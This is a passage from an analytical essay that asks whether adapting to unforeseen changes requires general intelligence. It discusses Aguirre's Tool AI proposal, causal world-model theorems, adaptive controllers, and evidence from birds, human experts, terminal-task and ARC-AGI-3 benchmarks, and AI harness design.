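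Aguirre considers the combination dangerous for the same reason. He expects it to concentrate power in a few companies, make weapons of mass destruction easier to develop and provoke conflict between states. He also argues that people could not control a system faster and more capable than themselves. He thinks many of these dangers would remain even if AI reliably did what its owners wanted, because the owners might want harmful things or come into conflict.

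He proposes that developers build what he calls Tool AI, which can be very capable but does not combine all three properties at a high level. A stock agent could run by itself because its job is narrow. A general model could advise the owner on how to survive an embargo, as long as the owner made the decisions. To prevent companies from going further, he wants governments to track and cap the computing power used to train and run AI. Developers who combined the three properties would face strict liability, so they would have to pay for any harm even if they had not been careless. Makers of more limited systems would have some protection from this liability. He thinks governments could enforce the caps because only a handful of companies make the specialised chips.

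Aguirre can accept the five premises and their conclusion about agents in charge of open-ended work, and still advise people not to put an agent in charge. His proposal also avoids one weakness of human backup, because people who make the important decisions every day keep their skills, unlike people who wait for an agent to call them.

The other weaknesses remain. People cannot approve decisions that are due within a second, and a company that employs them saves less money. A company that chose to keep people in charge could lose business to one that did not, which is a reason for Aguirre to rely on law instead of voluntary restraint. His case also depends on how dangerous general agents would be. Drexler, who takes the danger seriously, thinks a world with strong AI security services could withstand even superintelligent agents with hostile goals. If he is right, there is less reason to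 keep people in charge when doing so slows responses to wars and pandemics.

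## What adaptation requires

According to premise 5, only a general intelligence can work out a new policy without preparation or outside help. Several theorems describe what an agent must know to perform well after its environment changes. They support part of the premise, but a narrow agent can know everything they require.

### The causal-model theorem

In *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) represent an environment as a causal Bayesian network. The network consists of a diagram, in which arrows run from causes to effects and never form a loop, and the probability of each variable's values given its direct causes. They add a decision made by the agent and a utility that depends on the decision and some of the variables.

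A shift is an outside change to one or more variables that leaves the other causal mechanisms unchanged. For example, someone might fix a variable at one value, add a constant to it, or flip it from yes to no. A shift can also be a mixture, which makes one such change with probability q and another otherwise. Regret is again the shortfall from the best choice, here measured in expected utility.

Suppose the agent has no regret after any shift of this kind. Richens and Everitt prove that, for almost all decision problems that meet their assumptions, one can then work out the whole causal network upstream of the utility, including its probabilities, from the agent's choices. If the agent's regret is small but not zero, its choices give only an approximation of the network. The error grows in proportion to the regret, and weak causal links may be missing.

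*summary of robust agents learn causal world model*, an Alignment Forum post, gives the intuition. To keep utility high whatever changes, an agent has to account for the variables that directly affect utility, then the causes of those variables, and so on.

Correlations alone are not enough for an agent to adapt to a regime change. Suppose a shop's records show that ships tend to be late when the harbour is full. Congestion may delay the ships, or late ships may bunch together and fill the harbour. Both explanations fit the records, but they lead to different predictions about what happens if the port doubles the size of the harbour.

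### How choices reveal probabilities

The proof works by finding the shifts at which the agent changes its decision. In a hypothetical example, the agent is a shop that can buy its goods overseas or locally. Buying overseas earns $100 if the ship arrives on time and loses $100 if it is late. Buying locally earns $20 either way. The environment has two variables, whether the sea route is open and whether the ship is on time. The shop sees neither before it decides, but it knows which shift has occurred.

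An outsider knows the payoffs and wants to find p, the chance that the ship is on time when the route is closed:

1. The outsider closes the route, and the agent buys locally. Buying overseas would have earned 100p − 100(1 − p) = 200p − 100 dollars on average, so p must be below 60%.
2. The outsider instead makes sure that the ship arrives on time. The agent buys overseas, which earns $80 more than buying locally.
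3. The outsider mixes the two, closing the route with probability q and otherwise making sure the ship is on time. The average advantage of buying overseas is now q(200p − 120) + (1 − q) × 80.
4. The outsider varies q until the agent switches. The advantage is zero at that point, so p = 0.6 − 0.4(1 − q)/q.

If the agent switches at q = 0.5, then p is 20%. An agent that acted as if p were 50% would not switch until q = 0.8. At q = 0.65 it would still buy overseas and lose an average of $24 compared with buying locally, so it would incur regret.

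The outsider can then force the route open and repeat the procedure, this time mixing in a late ship. Suppose this gives a 90% chance that the ship is on time. Since that differs from the 20% chance when the route is forced closed, the route affects the ship, and because the network has no loops, the ship cannot also affect the route. If the same method gives a 76% chance of an on-time ship when nobody interferes with the route, then 0.9r + 0.2(1 − r) = 0.76, where r is the chance that the route is open, so r is 80%. The outsider now has the complete model without examining the agent's program.

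If the agent's regret can be as high as $8, it may switch anywhere between q = 0.45 and q = 0.55. The outsider can then say only that p is between about 11% and 27%. Richens and Everitt tested their procedure on 1,000 randomly generated problems with two hidden yes-or-no variables, and found that it could approximately recover the networks.

### The assumptions

The theorem covers only agents that cope with all mixtures of such changes to all the variables, which is a very large set of shifts. An agent that copes with fewer shifts may have a less complete model. The theorem also requires that the best decision depend on the environment, since an agent with one decision that is always right has nothing to learn. "Almost all" excludes finely balanced cases, such as a variable that affects how much profits vary but not their average.

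Richens and Everitt also assume that the agent's decision does not affect the environment. This assumption is more realistic for a program that classifies X-rays than for one that orders stock, because today's order affects next month's stock. *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) removes the assumption. Its example is an industrial robot that moves around a plant and transforms products.

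The theorem is still relevant to unforeseen changes, even though it assumes that someone tells the agent which shift has occurred. An agent that can cope without this information could also cope with it, by ignoring it. So an agent that isn't told about the shift needs at least the knowledge that the theorem requires of one that is.

Richens and Everitt also show the converse, that an accurate causal model is enough to work out a good policy after any such shift. A narrow stock agent with an accurate model of its routes, suppliers and customers could therefore recalculate its policy after any known change to them, even if it knew nothing else.

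### World models and many goals

The theorem concerns one goal in many environments, whereas *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) considers many goals in one environment. In that paper, a world model gives the probability of each possible next state after each action. The term has other meanings, and *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that a world model need not capture every aspect of the environment.

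Their agent sees the whole state of a finite environment whose rules never change, and it can get from any state to any other. Each goal is a sequence of up to n steps, or a choice between such sequences. For every goal, the agent's chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible. An outsider can then work out each P from the agent's choices, with an error of at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

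For P = 20%, δ = 10% and n = 101, this is about 6 percentage points. The outsider offers the agent a choice between two goals, such as opening a stiff door at most k times or more than k times in 100 attempts. If the agent starts to prefer "at most k" when k reaches about 20, the door must open about one time in five.

Agents that optimize only the result of their next action don't need such a model. Richens and colleagues prove that nothing about the probabilities can be inferred from such an agent's choices, even if those choices are perfect. In an experiment with 20 states and five actions, they also recovered fairly accurate models from agents that failed completely at some goals, as long as the agents did well on average.

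Later papers relax the assumptions. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to agents that choose partly at random and see only part of their environment, and shows that it holds even if they are competent at far fewer goals. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) assumes only good average performance. Nayebi stresses that an agent need not represent distinctions that its tasks never test. If the tasks come from several regimes, the agent has to keep track of which regime it is in.

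Richens and colleagues conclude that coping with new environments requires strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals in the same environment. This weakens the case for breadth that the results above seem to make, because an agent can be capable of a wide range of tasks and still be unprepared for a regime change. For example, an agent that can predict how its own actions affect the ships and the harbour can plan for any goal involving them. But it may not know whether congestion causes delays or delays cause congestion, so it could not predict the effect of a bigger harbour.

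### When the agent must notice the change itself

In *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?*, Yamin, Deka and colleagues (2026) consider an agent that must infer which environment it is in from what has happened so far. They prove that if two environments require different actions in the same observed state, a nearly optimal agent's memory must differ between them.

The stock agent faces this situation when it has 2,330 units left. In peacetime it should reorder now, but in wartime it should have reordered long ago and should now look for an emergency supplier. Suppose it always reaches this stock level, the wrong decision costs at least $100, and its average loss is at most $10 in both war and peace. If later losses aren't discounted, it can be wrong at most 10% of the time in each. Since its decision depends on its memory, someone who saw only that memory could tell war from peace at least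 90% of the time.

The agent doesn't need to tell the two environments apart if one action works well in both, as when the same order suits both a war and a strike. But Yamin and colleagues assume that the hidden environment stays the same throughout an episode, so their proof doesn't cover a war that breaks out partway through.

*Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* (2026) describes one way for an agent to meet the requirement. The agent assigns probabilities to combinations of the current state and the shift that may have occurred, and uses these probabilities to plan. It can do this only for shifts that its model can represent.

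### What the theorems leave open

The theorems establish that a sufficiently adaptable agent has a causal model, which is a much weaker claim than premise 5. Richens and Everitt give the example of a doctor who moves to a ward where the patients have received a treatment with side effects. The doctor cannot experiment on them, and so needs to know how the treatment, the diseases and the symptoms affect one another. This requires a lot of medical knowledge, but no knowledge of shipping or tax law.

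It is less clear how far upstream the model has to go. If a war affects the shop only by closing the sea route, an agent that knows the route is closed can ignore the war. But if the war also makes customers hoard food, it is a common cause of late deliveries and higher demand, and Richens and Everitt require the set of variables to include all common causes. Few people could list in advance everything that might affect both a shop's suppliers and its customers.

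Richens and Everitt's theorem excludes shifts that add variables or change the utility. A new law that bans a supplier can do both, because the legality of an order becomes a new variable and a fine changes what the order is worth. The theorem therefore does not apply to the changes that best fit the word "unforeseen".

The theorem also doesn't specify how the agent gets its causal knowledge. Some of it can come from data collected after the change, so the agent doesn't have to store an answer to every shift in advance. Richens and colleagues conclude that agents will need to learn partly during deployment wherever developers cannot feasibly learn in advance how the environment works. How quickly the agent can interact with the environment then limits how quickly it learns.

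### Narrow learners

Some very narrow systems already learn in this way. An adaptive controller, for example, is a program that runs a machine and keeps re-estimating how the machine responds. Suppose each unit of fuel raises a furnace's temperature by 2 degrees. To raise it by 10 degrees, the controller burns 5 units. Then the fuel quality drops, and 5 units raise the temperature by only 5 degrees. The controller revises its estimate to 1 degree per unit and burns 5 more. It has adapted after one observation, with no information about the fuel except its effect on the temperature.

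Online learning, the study of algorithms that update after every result, offers guarantees for environments that change repeatedly. Suppose a stock agent has a list of N = 100 delivery patterns, each with its own average and spread. Before each delivery, it assumes a probability of α = 2% that the pattern has switched to another one on the list. If the pattern actually changes k times in T deliveries, the logarithm of the probability that the agent gives to the whole record is lower than that of someone who always knew the current pattern by at most

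ln N + k × ln((N − 1)/α) + (T − 1 − k) × ln(1/(1 − α))

With two changes in 100 deliveries, this is 4.6 + 17.0 + 2.0 = 23.6, an average shortfall of about 21% per delivery. Nobody has to tell the agent when the changes happen or what causes them. The guarantee extends the earlier inequality for an ideal Bayesian agent and shares its weakness of covering only patterns on the list.

Developers can train a four-legged robot's controller in simulation on many kinds of ground, much as Akkaya and colleagues trained the robot hand. The controller receives data on recent joint movements, so it can detect that the feet are slipping and change the robot's gait within a few steps. It can do this without identifying the ground as icy or muddy, and without a concept of ice.

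These learners are counterexamples to premise 5 if "general intelligence" means breadth, because each works out a new policy after a change but can do nothing else. Someone who takes general intelligence to mean adaptation could reply that the learners adapt only to a small family of changes that their designers chose.

### New values and new variables

All three examples are changes of parameters, in which the values of quantities the learner already tracks change. In the furnace example, the effect of each unit of fuel changes but the equation stays the same. In a change of structure, the equation itself is wrong, because a causal link has appeared or disappeared or because a new factor matters.

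If a blocked pipe stops fuel from reaching the burner, the controller's estimate falls towards zero, and the controller calls for more and more fuel. No value of its one parameter would make it check the pipe. The stock agent does much the same when it treats a banned supplier as a slow one and orders earlier.

A causal model can make a change of parameters easier to learn. In the two-variable example, suppose a war lowers the chance that the sea route is open from 80% to 10%. A model that runs from cause to effect needs only one new number, because a closed route delays ships as much as before. It then predicts that 27% of ships will be on time. A model that runs from effect to cause needs three new numbers. The share of ships on time falls from 76% to 27%, and the chance that the route is open falls from 95% to 33% when a ship is on time and from 33% to 1% when it is late. *An Analysis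 of the Adaptation Speed of Causal Models* (2020) finds that the causal model adapts faster by a large factor when the change affects the cause, as it does here.

A narrow system can sometimes cope with a change of structure. *Towards Generalizable Reinforcement Learning via Causality-Guided Self-Adaptive Representations* (2024) treats changed parameters and newly added variables separately, and gives conditions under which an agent can identify either or both. So an agent can sometimes detect a new variable from its effect on what the agent observes. It could not detect a law this way before the law affected anything it observes, so the stock agent would have to read about the ban to obey it from the first day.

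### The case for specialised systems that adapt

*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026), by Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues including Yann LeCun, rejects general intelligence as a goal and argues that not even people have it. Evolution made people good at what they needed to survive, such as walking and recognising objects. They seem general to themselves because they cannot perceive their blind spots. Magnus Carlsen is probably the best human chess player ever, but programs that are not especially hard to write play far better. Some animals navigate by echolocation, which people cannot do well.

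Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk object that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. They say that a brain, like a general-purpose computer, could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that people have limited time, memory and attention, so they can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

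This dispute has little bearing on premise 5. A shop manager has weeks to deal with an embargo, so what she could learn in unlimited time is irrelevant. She also doesn't need to handle most possible problems, only those that actual wars, laws and competitors cause.

Goldfeder and colleagues also argue that specialists perform better. A system with limited resources can devote more of them to each task when it has fewer tasks, and training on conflicting tasks at once can make it worse at each. AlphaFold improved on earlier methods of predicting protein shapes by concentrating on that one problem. Goldfeder and colleagues expect that a system that also had to fold laundry would predict protein shapes less well, unless it contained a specialised part for doing so.

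Goldfeder and colleagues also cite the no-free-lunch theorem, but it favours neither specialists nor generalists. The argument from limited resources is better, though its strength depends on how much the tasks have in common. They acknowledge that training on several tasks can help when the tasks share a structure.

They propose "Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence" in place of general intelligence. A system has it if it can adapt to outperform people at any task people can do, and can also adapt to useful tasks that people cannot do. They would measure progress by how quickly a system learns new tasks, because nobody could test an endless list of possible skills. They leave open how to decide which tasks are useful.

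A system that could learn any human task would be far from narrow, and it would have general intelligence in the sense of adaptation, whatever its developers called it. The furnace controller adapts after a single observation but could never learn to fold laundry or predict protein structures. Goldfeder and colleagues say that their definition is closest to Chollet's and object mainly to the word "general". Their paper therefore argues against requiring breadth of skill, but it gives no reason to think that a narrow learner can handle open-ended work.

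### Changes from outside the job

Defenders of breadth can reply that in open-ended work, the next change may come from law, politics or technology. Within a few years, a shop might have to deal with a closed sea route, a ban on its main supplier, a new payment system and a rival that sells through an app. How quickly an agent adapts to each depends on what it already knows. A stock-control agent with no concept of a licence cannot quickly find out that it needs one. Since the field of the next change is unknown, nobody can choose the right specialist knowledge in advance.

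This also weakens the claim that the causal model needs to cover only one domain. In principle, a shop's domain includes everything that affects its profit, including parliaments and shipping lanes. Goldfeder and colleagues themselves write that specialising in a wide range of tasks requires "the ability to learn generic knowledge".

A job requires more breadth the more often changes come from unfamiliar fields. Suppose a shop has to survive five serious, independent changes. An agent that can adapt to 80% of such changes has a 33% chance of coping with all five. The chance rises to 77% for an agent that can adapt to 95% of them, and to 95% for one that can adapt to 99%. If nearly all the changes that matter to a warehouse affect delivery times and prices, a narrow learner may be able to adapt to 99% of them. It could probably adapt to far fewer of the changes facing the chief executive in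 Ngo's example, whose decisions involve competitors, governments and staff.

Goldfeder and colleagues suggest combining specialists into larger systems where necessary, with engineers designing how they work together. Such a system can handle a new law if it includes a legal specialist and passes the problem to it. But after an unforeseen change, some part of the system has to recognise that the missing shipment is a legal problem, and engineers cannot write a rule for every such case. At least that part needs broad knowledge, even if it leaves the work to specialists.

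The table gives an example of each combination of breadth and adaptation.

| | Adapts slowly or not at all | Adapts quickly |
|---|---|---|
| **Narrow** | A stock agent with a fixed reorder point. It runs out of stock when the sea route closes. | A stock agent that re-estimates delivery times after every shipment. It recovers from the closure but goes on ordering from a banned supplier. |
| **Broad** | A collection of 1,000 programs, each trained for a different office task and then frozen. It can draft contracts and do the accounts, but goes on using the old law. | An experienced shop manager. She finds another supplier after the closure, and reads the new law or asks a lawyer about it. |

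Many systems fall between these extremes. DeepMind's Adaptive Agent, for instance, quickly learns a wide range of new tasks, but only within one simulated world.

If a sea route closes, the shop needs an agent from the right-hand column, and the narrow one is enough. Under the ban, the narrow learner fails however quickly it adapts, and the frozen collection fails despite its breadth. Premise 5 is therefore false for changes of parameters, but much more plausible for changes that introduce something outside the agent's description of its work, provided nobody else supplies the missing knowledge. If a lawyer tells the shop about the ban and an engineer adds a list of permitted suppliers, the narrow learner can go back to ordering stock.

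## How animals, people and general-purpose models cope with new conditions

If premise 5 is right, more general intelligences should do better after a shift, which researchers can test. The ideal experiment would put a narrow learner and a general intelligence through the same unforeseen change, with the same information and time to learn. Most studies instead compare animals, people or models of differing ability. These studies can show whether general ability helps, but not whether an agent could cope without it.

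### Birds released in new regions

Birds released in regions where their species has never lived have to cope with unfamiliar food, predators and weather. In *Big Brains, Enhanced Cognition, and Response of Birds to Novel Environments* (2005), Daniel Sol and colleagues compared more than 600 such releases and found that species with large brains for their body size were more likely to establish lasting populations. The paper attributes their success to behaviour, because large-brained species also more often invent new ways of feeding.

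Biologists disagree about what brain size measures. Susan Healy and Candy Rowe argued in 2007 that the parts of a brain have different functions, so its total volume is a poor measure of any one ability. Researchers later counted neurons in parrots and songbirds and found them unusually densely packed, which makes brain size an even rougher guide to ability.

A species can also establish itself without much intelligence. Pheasants have small brains for their size, yet they live wild across much of Europe and North America, where hunters released them in large numbers. A release counts as a success even if nine birds in ten die, as long as the rest breed, but the owner of a single shop cannot rely on numbers this way.

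### When experience stops helping

People lost little of their ability when researchers altered Atari games, but experience in a job doesn't always help after the job changes. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, who had long disagreed about expert judgment, agreed on two conditions for trusting an expert's intuition. The environment must contain regular signs of what will happen next, and the expert must have had enough practice and feedback to learn them. Fire commanders often meet both conditions, while people who pick stocks or make long-term political forecasts do not.

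A regime change can remove both conditions at once, because the old signs stop being valid and nobody has practised with the new ones. Kahneman and Klein warn that people can feel just as confident when their intuition has no basis. A manager with a feel for which suppliers are reliable may go on trusting it after the sea route closes. She can still work out how to handle the embargo by reasoning, but that takes longer than intuition and draws on different knowledge.

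Philip Tetlock collected tens of thousands of forecasts from 284 political and economic experts for *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). On average, the experts did worse than simple rules that extrapolated recent trends, and specialists did hardly better than well-informed people from other fields. Experts who drew on many different ideas forecast better than those who applied one big idea to everything. That last result gives some support to breadth, but only for predicting events, and a manager who failed to predict an embargo may still respond well once it begins.

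The psychologist Paul Meehl gave an example of when people should overrule a formula. The formula predicts whether a man will go to the cinema, but anyone who learns that he has just broken his leg should ignore its prediction, however accurate it has been in the past. People can use this information because they understand what a broken leg does, whereas the formula has no input for it.

People too often think special circumstances justify overriding a model's forecast. Robert Fildes and colleagues (2009), in *Effective Forecasting and Judgmental Adjustments*, studied more than 60,000 sales forecasts at four companies where planners could adjust a computer program's forecasts. Large adjustments tended to improve accuracy most, probably because planners made them for a definite reason, such as a promotion. Small adjustments often made forecasts worse, and upward adjustments were much less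 likely to help than downward ones.

Suppose a planner overrides a program after two real changes and saves $5,000 each time. If she also makes 60 needless adjustments that cost $200 each, the company loses $2,000 overall. General intelligence helps her respond to the real changes, but the company gains only if she mostly leaves the program alone the rest of the time.

### Terminal tasks with one false assumption

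Language models are the broadest artificial systems available, and developers can use them as agents by letting them act on a computer. Singh and colleagues tested such agents on terminal tasks, in which the agent types text commands to do jobs such as processing files or repairing software. They changed one thing that the usual solution took for granted and kept the goal the same. Their automated procedure used GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model, in every role:

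1. The model attempts the original task eight times. It then lists what the successful attempts assumed, for example that a certain folder is writable.
2. It alters the computer so that one assumption is false. The agent's instructions and the criteria for success stay the same.
3. The program keeps the altered task only if the original reference solution now fails, a revised solution works, and GPT-5.5 succeeds at least once in eight new attempts.
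4. The model reads through the attempts to check that the successful ones dealt with the change and that none of them cheated.

The main test set had 140 pairs of tasks. Seven models attempted each task five times, without being told that anything had changed. The last column gives success on the altered tasks as a share of success on the originals.

| Model | Original tasks (%) | Altered tasks (%) | Share kept (%) |
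|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 97.0 | 74.5 | 77 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 94.5 | 61.9 | 66 |
| Kimi-2.6 | 92.7 | 74.7 | 81 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 89.4 | 74.2 | 83 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 78.6 | 29.4 | 37 |
| Grok-4.20 | 71.9 | 35.5 | 49 |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 64.5 | 23.6 | 37 |
| Average | 84.1 | 53.4 | 63 |

The average adaptation gap, the fall in success when an assumption becomes false, was 30.7 percentage points on one set of tasks and 26.0 and 16.5 points on two others.

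Singh and colleagues stress that success on the original tasks does not reliably predict adaptation. GPT-5.4-mini beat DeepSeek-V4-Flash by 5 points on the original tasks but trailed it by 12 points on the altered ones. Across all seven models, however, the two success rates correlate at 0.92. Seven models are a small sample, and nobody measured their general intelligence separately, but the correlation fits the view that more capable agents usually cope better.

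A fixed script would have scored zero on every altered task, because the procedure kept only changes that made the original solution fail. Even the weakest model succeeded more than a third as often as it had on the original tasks. The experiment included no narrow learner, so it cannot show whether breadth was necessary.

The selection of tasks also affects the scores. The test included only altered tasks that GPT-5.5 had solved at least once, which favors it. On the other hand, the changes targeted assumptions in GPT-5.5's own solutions. This seems to have made little difference to the other models, which ran into the changed component in at least 90.7% of their attempts. Because the procedure looked for changes that would break a solution, the results are weak evidence of how often ordinary software updates would do so.

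### From recognising a change to revising the plan

In one task, the agent had to count the lines in a set of log files that contained words such as "ERROR". The altered computer stored the same text in a different encoding, which put an extra zero byte after each letter, so the usual search found nothing. In one attempt, GPT-5.4-mini treated the counts of zero as suspicious, looked at the raw bytes and converted the text before counting. In another, the stronger GPT-5.5 also treated the counts as suspicious, but repeated its search and reported that the words were absent. These are single attempts that the researchers chose as illustrations, but they show that an agent can detect a problem without solving it.

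Singh and colleagues used a GPT-5.5-based judge to mark how far the agent got in responding to the change in every attempt on the main altered tasks. GPT-5.5 recognised the change in 80.6% of its attempts and Grok-4.20 in 80.0%. GPT-5.5 identified the cause in 78.5% and revised its plan in 77.5%, while Grok-4.20 identified the cause in only 55.3% and revised its plan in 47.1%. When GPT-5.5 recognised a change, it therefore found the cause about 97% of the time, compared with about 69% for Grok-4.20.

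The weaker models repeated failed commands more often and gave up sooner. The three best adapters took an average of 1.4 to 2.2 more turns on the altered tasks than on the originals, while the three worst took less than one extra turn. In one attempt at a task that required starting a server, GPT-5.4-mini kept using the same blocked launch command. In another attempt, it read the error log and started the server without that command.

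The same model can adapt in one attempt and fail in the next, so adaptation depends partly on how much an agent investigates. More reasoning between actions raised GPT-5.4-mini's success rate on altered tasks from 41.5% to 61.9%. But Kimi-2.6 did best with a medium amount, and its success rate fell from 74.7% to 70.8% at the highest setting.

The researchers also ran a version in which they told the agents in the instructions exactly what had changed, but not what to do about it. This recovered 71.7% of the loss on average, and between 59.2% and 82.1% for individual models. The agents could usually deal with the change once they knew about it, so most of the loss came from having to discover it during the work. A short message from a person or a monitoring program might help about as much, as when Waymo began telling its cars that their region was blacked out. This strengthens the case against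 premise 4 for changes that somebody else notices in time.

### What training does to the adaptation gap

Singh and colleagues then trained Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model, on 8,000 ordinary terminal tasks using GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning. The model's success rate rose from 36.3% to 56.9% on the original tasks but only from 7.1% to 11.1% on the altered ones, so the gap widened from 29.2 to 45.8 percentage points.

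Training made the model better at the tasks but no better at coping with changes to them. It doesn't seem to have made the model more fragile either, since the model kept just under 20% of its success when the tasks changed, both before and after training.

Replacing half of the training tasks with altered ones had a much larger effect. Success on the original tasks barely changed, at 56.2%, while success on the altered test tasks rose to 27.6%. The gap therefore fell to 28.6 points, and the model kept 49% of its success. None of the test tasks had appeared in training, but the same procedure had generated the alterations for both, so the model had practised on similar changes. DeepMind's Adaptive Agent had likewise practised on tasks from the same simulated world. On a second set of test tasks, success after a change rose only from 2.7% to 4.1%.

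The researchers also tried pairing each altered training task with its original and requiring the model to label every action as executing, inspecting, diagnosing, revising or verifying. With both changes, success rose to 37.9% on the altered tasks and 64.3% on the originals. Having to state what each action was for apparently helped the model, but extra rewards for particular patterns of labels added little, and one such reward lowered success on the altered tasks to 25.1%.

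These results suggest that wider training and general intelligence can both help. Practice with broken assumptions made a small model, broad but weak, more adaptable without making it larger. GPT-5.5 still did twice as well on the altered tasks as the best version of that model.

### ARC-AGI-3

The terminal tasks are familiar jobs with an unfamiliar obstacle. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026), a set of puzzle games from the foundation that runs Chollet's benchmarks, tests what an agent does when almost everything is unfamiliar. The player sees a 64 by 64 grid of coloured cells and has a few keys and sometimes a cursor. Nobody explains the rules or the aim, so the player has to work out both by experiment. The games contain no words, numbers or cultural symbols, and knowledge of history or law doesn't help.

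The score depends on how few actions the player needs. For each completed level,

level score = (human actions / agent's actions)²

with a cap slightly above 100%. If a typical successful person needs 10 actions and the agent needs 20, it scores 25%. If it needs 100, it scores 1%. Later levels count more, and an uncompleted level scores zero. This comes close to Chollet's definition of intelligence as efficient learning, because an agent that tries everything until something works gets almost no credit.

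The foundation states that humans can solve 100% of the games, meaning that at least two of the ten people who tried each game completed it on first contact. A typical person would not necessarily complete every game. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the logs that the average human tester would have scored 48%.

When ARC-AGI-3 launched in March 2026, the best general-purpose model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. By 24 July, Claude Opus 5 had reached 30.2% (ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5*, 2026). In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% under the standard conditions and 99.9% with OpenAI's own memory features (ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*). OpenAI launched its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November (IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work*). A day later, TecStudio's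 *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reported that the new model had scored 100%. That would be a gain of 0.1 points over GPT-6 Astra if the run used OpenAI's memory features, or about 37 points if it was done under the standard conditions.

With OpenAI's features, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median successful person on 96% of levels. Once a model has worked out a game's rules, it generally carries out a solution about as efficiently as a person. Before the launch, ARC Prize had expected models to need far more exploration than people, even in games they eventually solved.

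GPT-6 Astra's notes also suggest how it did this. It recorded objects, positions and rules in a compact notation of its own. When ARC Prize let it write and run code, it built a small model of each game. In a maze with moving guards, it wrote one program to predict their patrols and another to compare its predictions with what happened. Given the theorems about world models, one would expect this of an agent that performs well on many goals, though the notes alone do not prove that GPT-6 Astra relied on them.

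By September, general-purpose models could learn unfamiliar rules efficiently, at least in this kind of game. But learning new rules is a different problem from noticing that old ones have stopped working. In ARC-AGI-3 the agent is expected to learn everything from the start, and later levels build on earlier ones. The stock agent begins with a policy that has worked for years and has to detect that it may no longer be reliable. ARC Prize notes that the games are deterministic and have fixed goals, and it does not claim that GPT-6 Astra is a general intelligence on human terms.

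The 99.9% run was also expensive, costing $18,817 for 55 games, or about $342 per game. The foundation paid its human testers about $13 per game attempted, plus $5 for each one completed.

### Why the harness matters

A harness is the software that connects a model to its task. It passes on observations, carries out the model's actions and determines how much of the past the model can still consult. OpenAI investigated the ARC-AGI-3 harness because GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, had scored only 7.8% even though it could finish complicated commercial video games.

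The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could see its earlier moves and brief notes, but not the reasoning behind them, so it had to work out the game again each turn. Once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part. OpenAI changed the harness to keep the reasoning and summarise old material. On the public games, the score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as much text.

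The effect was just as striking for GPT-6 Astra, which scored 96.7% with OpenAI's memory features even with its reasoning setting switched off. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that this is 34 points higher than the same model scored at maximum reasoning under the standard conditions. TNW also corrects its own earlier comparison of 99.9% for GPT-6 Astra with 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, because those scores come from different harnesses. Under the same conditions, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still a very large improvement.

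Memory matters this much because companies freeze a language model's parameters when they deploy it, partly so that new training doesn't overwrite what the model already knows (Transformer). Patel's argument that models cannot learn on the job is about this limit. A frozen model can still adapt through its memory, as OpenAI's robot hand did, so a harness that erases the memory makes the model behave more like a fixed policy.

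In a short game, notes may be all the agent needs. Over several years in a shop, it would have to decide which of thousands of notes still applied after the war. Updating the parameters might solve this, but Transformer reports a warning from the computer scientist Yejin Choi that safety tests may no longer be valid for a model that keeps learning after them.

A harness can also contain much of the intelligence. The ARC Prize Foundation hired researchers to build harnesses for three of the public games and tested them on other games. On a variant of one game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% without a harness and 97.1% with one of these, but on another game it scored 0% either way. The foundation concluded that people had built useful strategies into the harness, and that these didn't carry over to every new game. This objection applies less to OpenAI's memory features, since they contain nothing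 specific to the games.

A simpler system also did surprisingly well in a 2025 preview competition. The winning entry was a small neural network that learned which actions would change the screen and used this to search for a solution. It scored 12.58% on hidden games without language or any knowledge of the world. The general-purpose models that scored below 1% in March 2026 played different games, so the results are not directly comparable. Still, a narrow learner can make some progress in an unfamiliar environment, and general-purpose models did not start with an obvious advantage.

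Results with robots also depend on the software around the model. In November 2026, Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models, tested nine general-purpose models on a simulated humanoid robot. According to Laurente-Ticong's *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark*, each model had five practice runs per task, and could save instructions for itself, before it faced scenes with different layouts and lighting. GPT-6.2 Astra came first with 71.0 points out of 100, while GPT-6 Astra, which had scored almost perfectly on the puzzle games, got 46.1.

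All nine models earned full marks for navigating a warehouse, but none of them got any laundry into a washing machine. Their main difficulty was grasping objects, which would have been a problem in the practice scenes too, so the scores don't show how much the changed scenes hurt performance. In a separate experiment with real robot arms, GPT-6 or its successor stood bottles upright in five of ten attempts, and the same model succeeded in all ten with better control software.

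### Trading and running a business

Puzzle games and terminal tasks last minutes or hours, while the argument concerns agents that people leave in charge for months. Simulations of trading and business are closer to that situation.

Several early papers reported that language models could beat the stock market, but they tested only a few well-known shares over short periods. In *Can LLM-based Financial Investing Strategies Outperform the Market in Long Run?* (2025), Weixian Waylon Li and colleagues built a testing system called FINSABER, repeated such comparisons over two decades and more than 100 shares, and found that most of the advantage disappeared. The models' strategies were too cautious when the market was rising, so they earned less than buying and holding would have, and too aggressive when it was falling, so they lost heavily.

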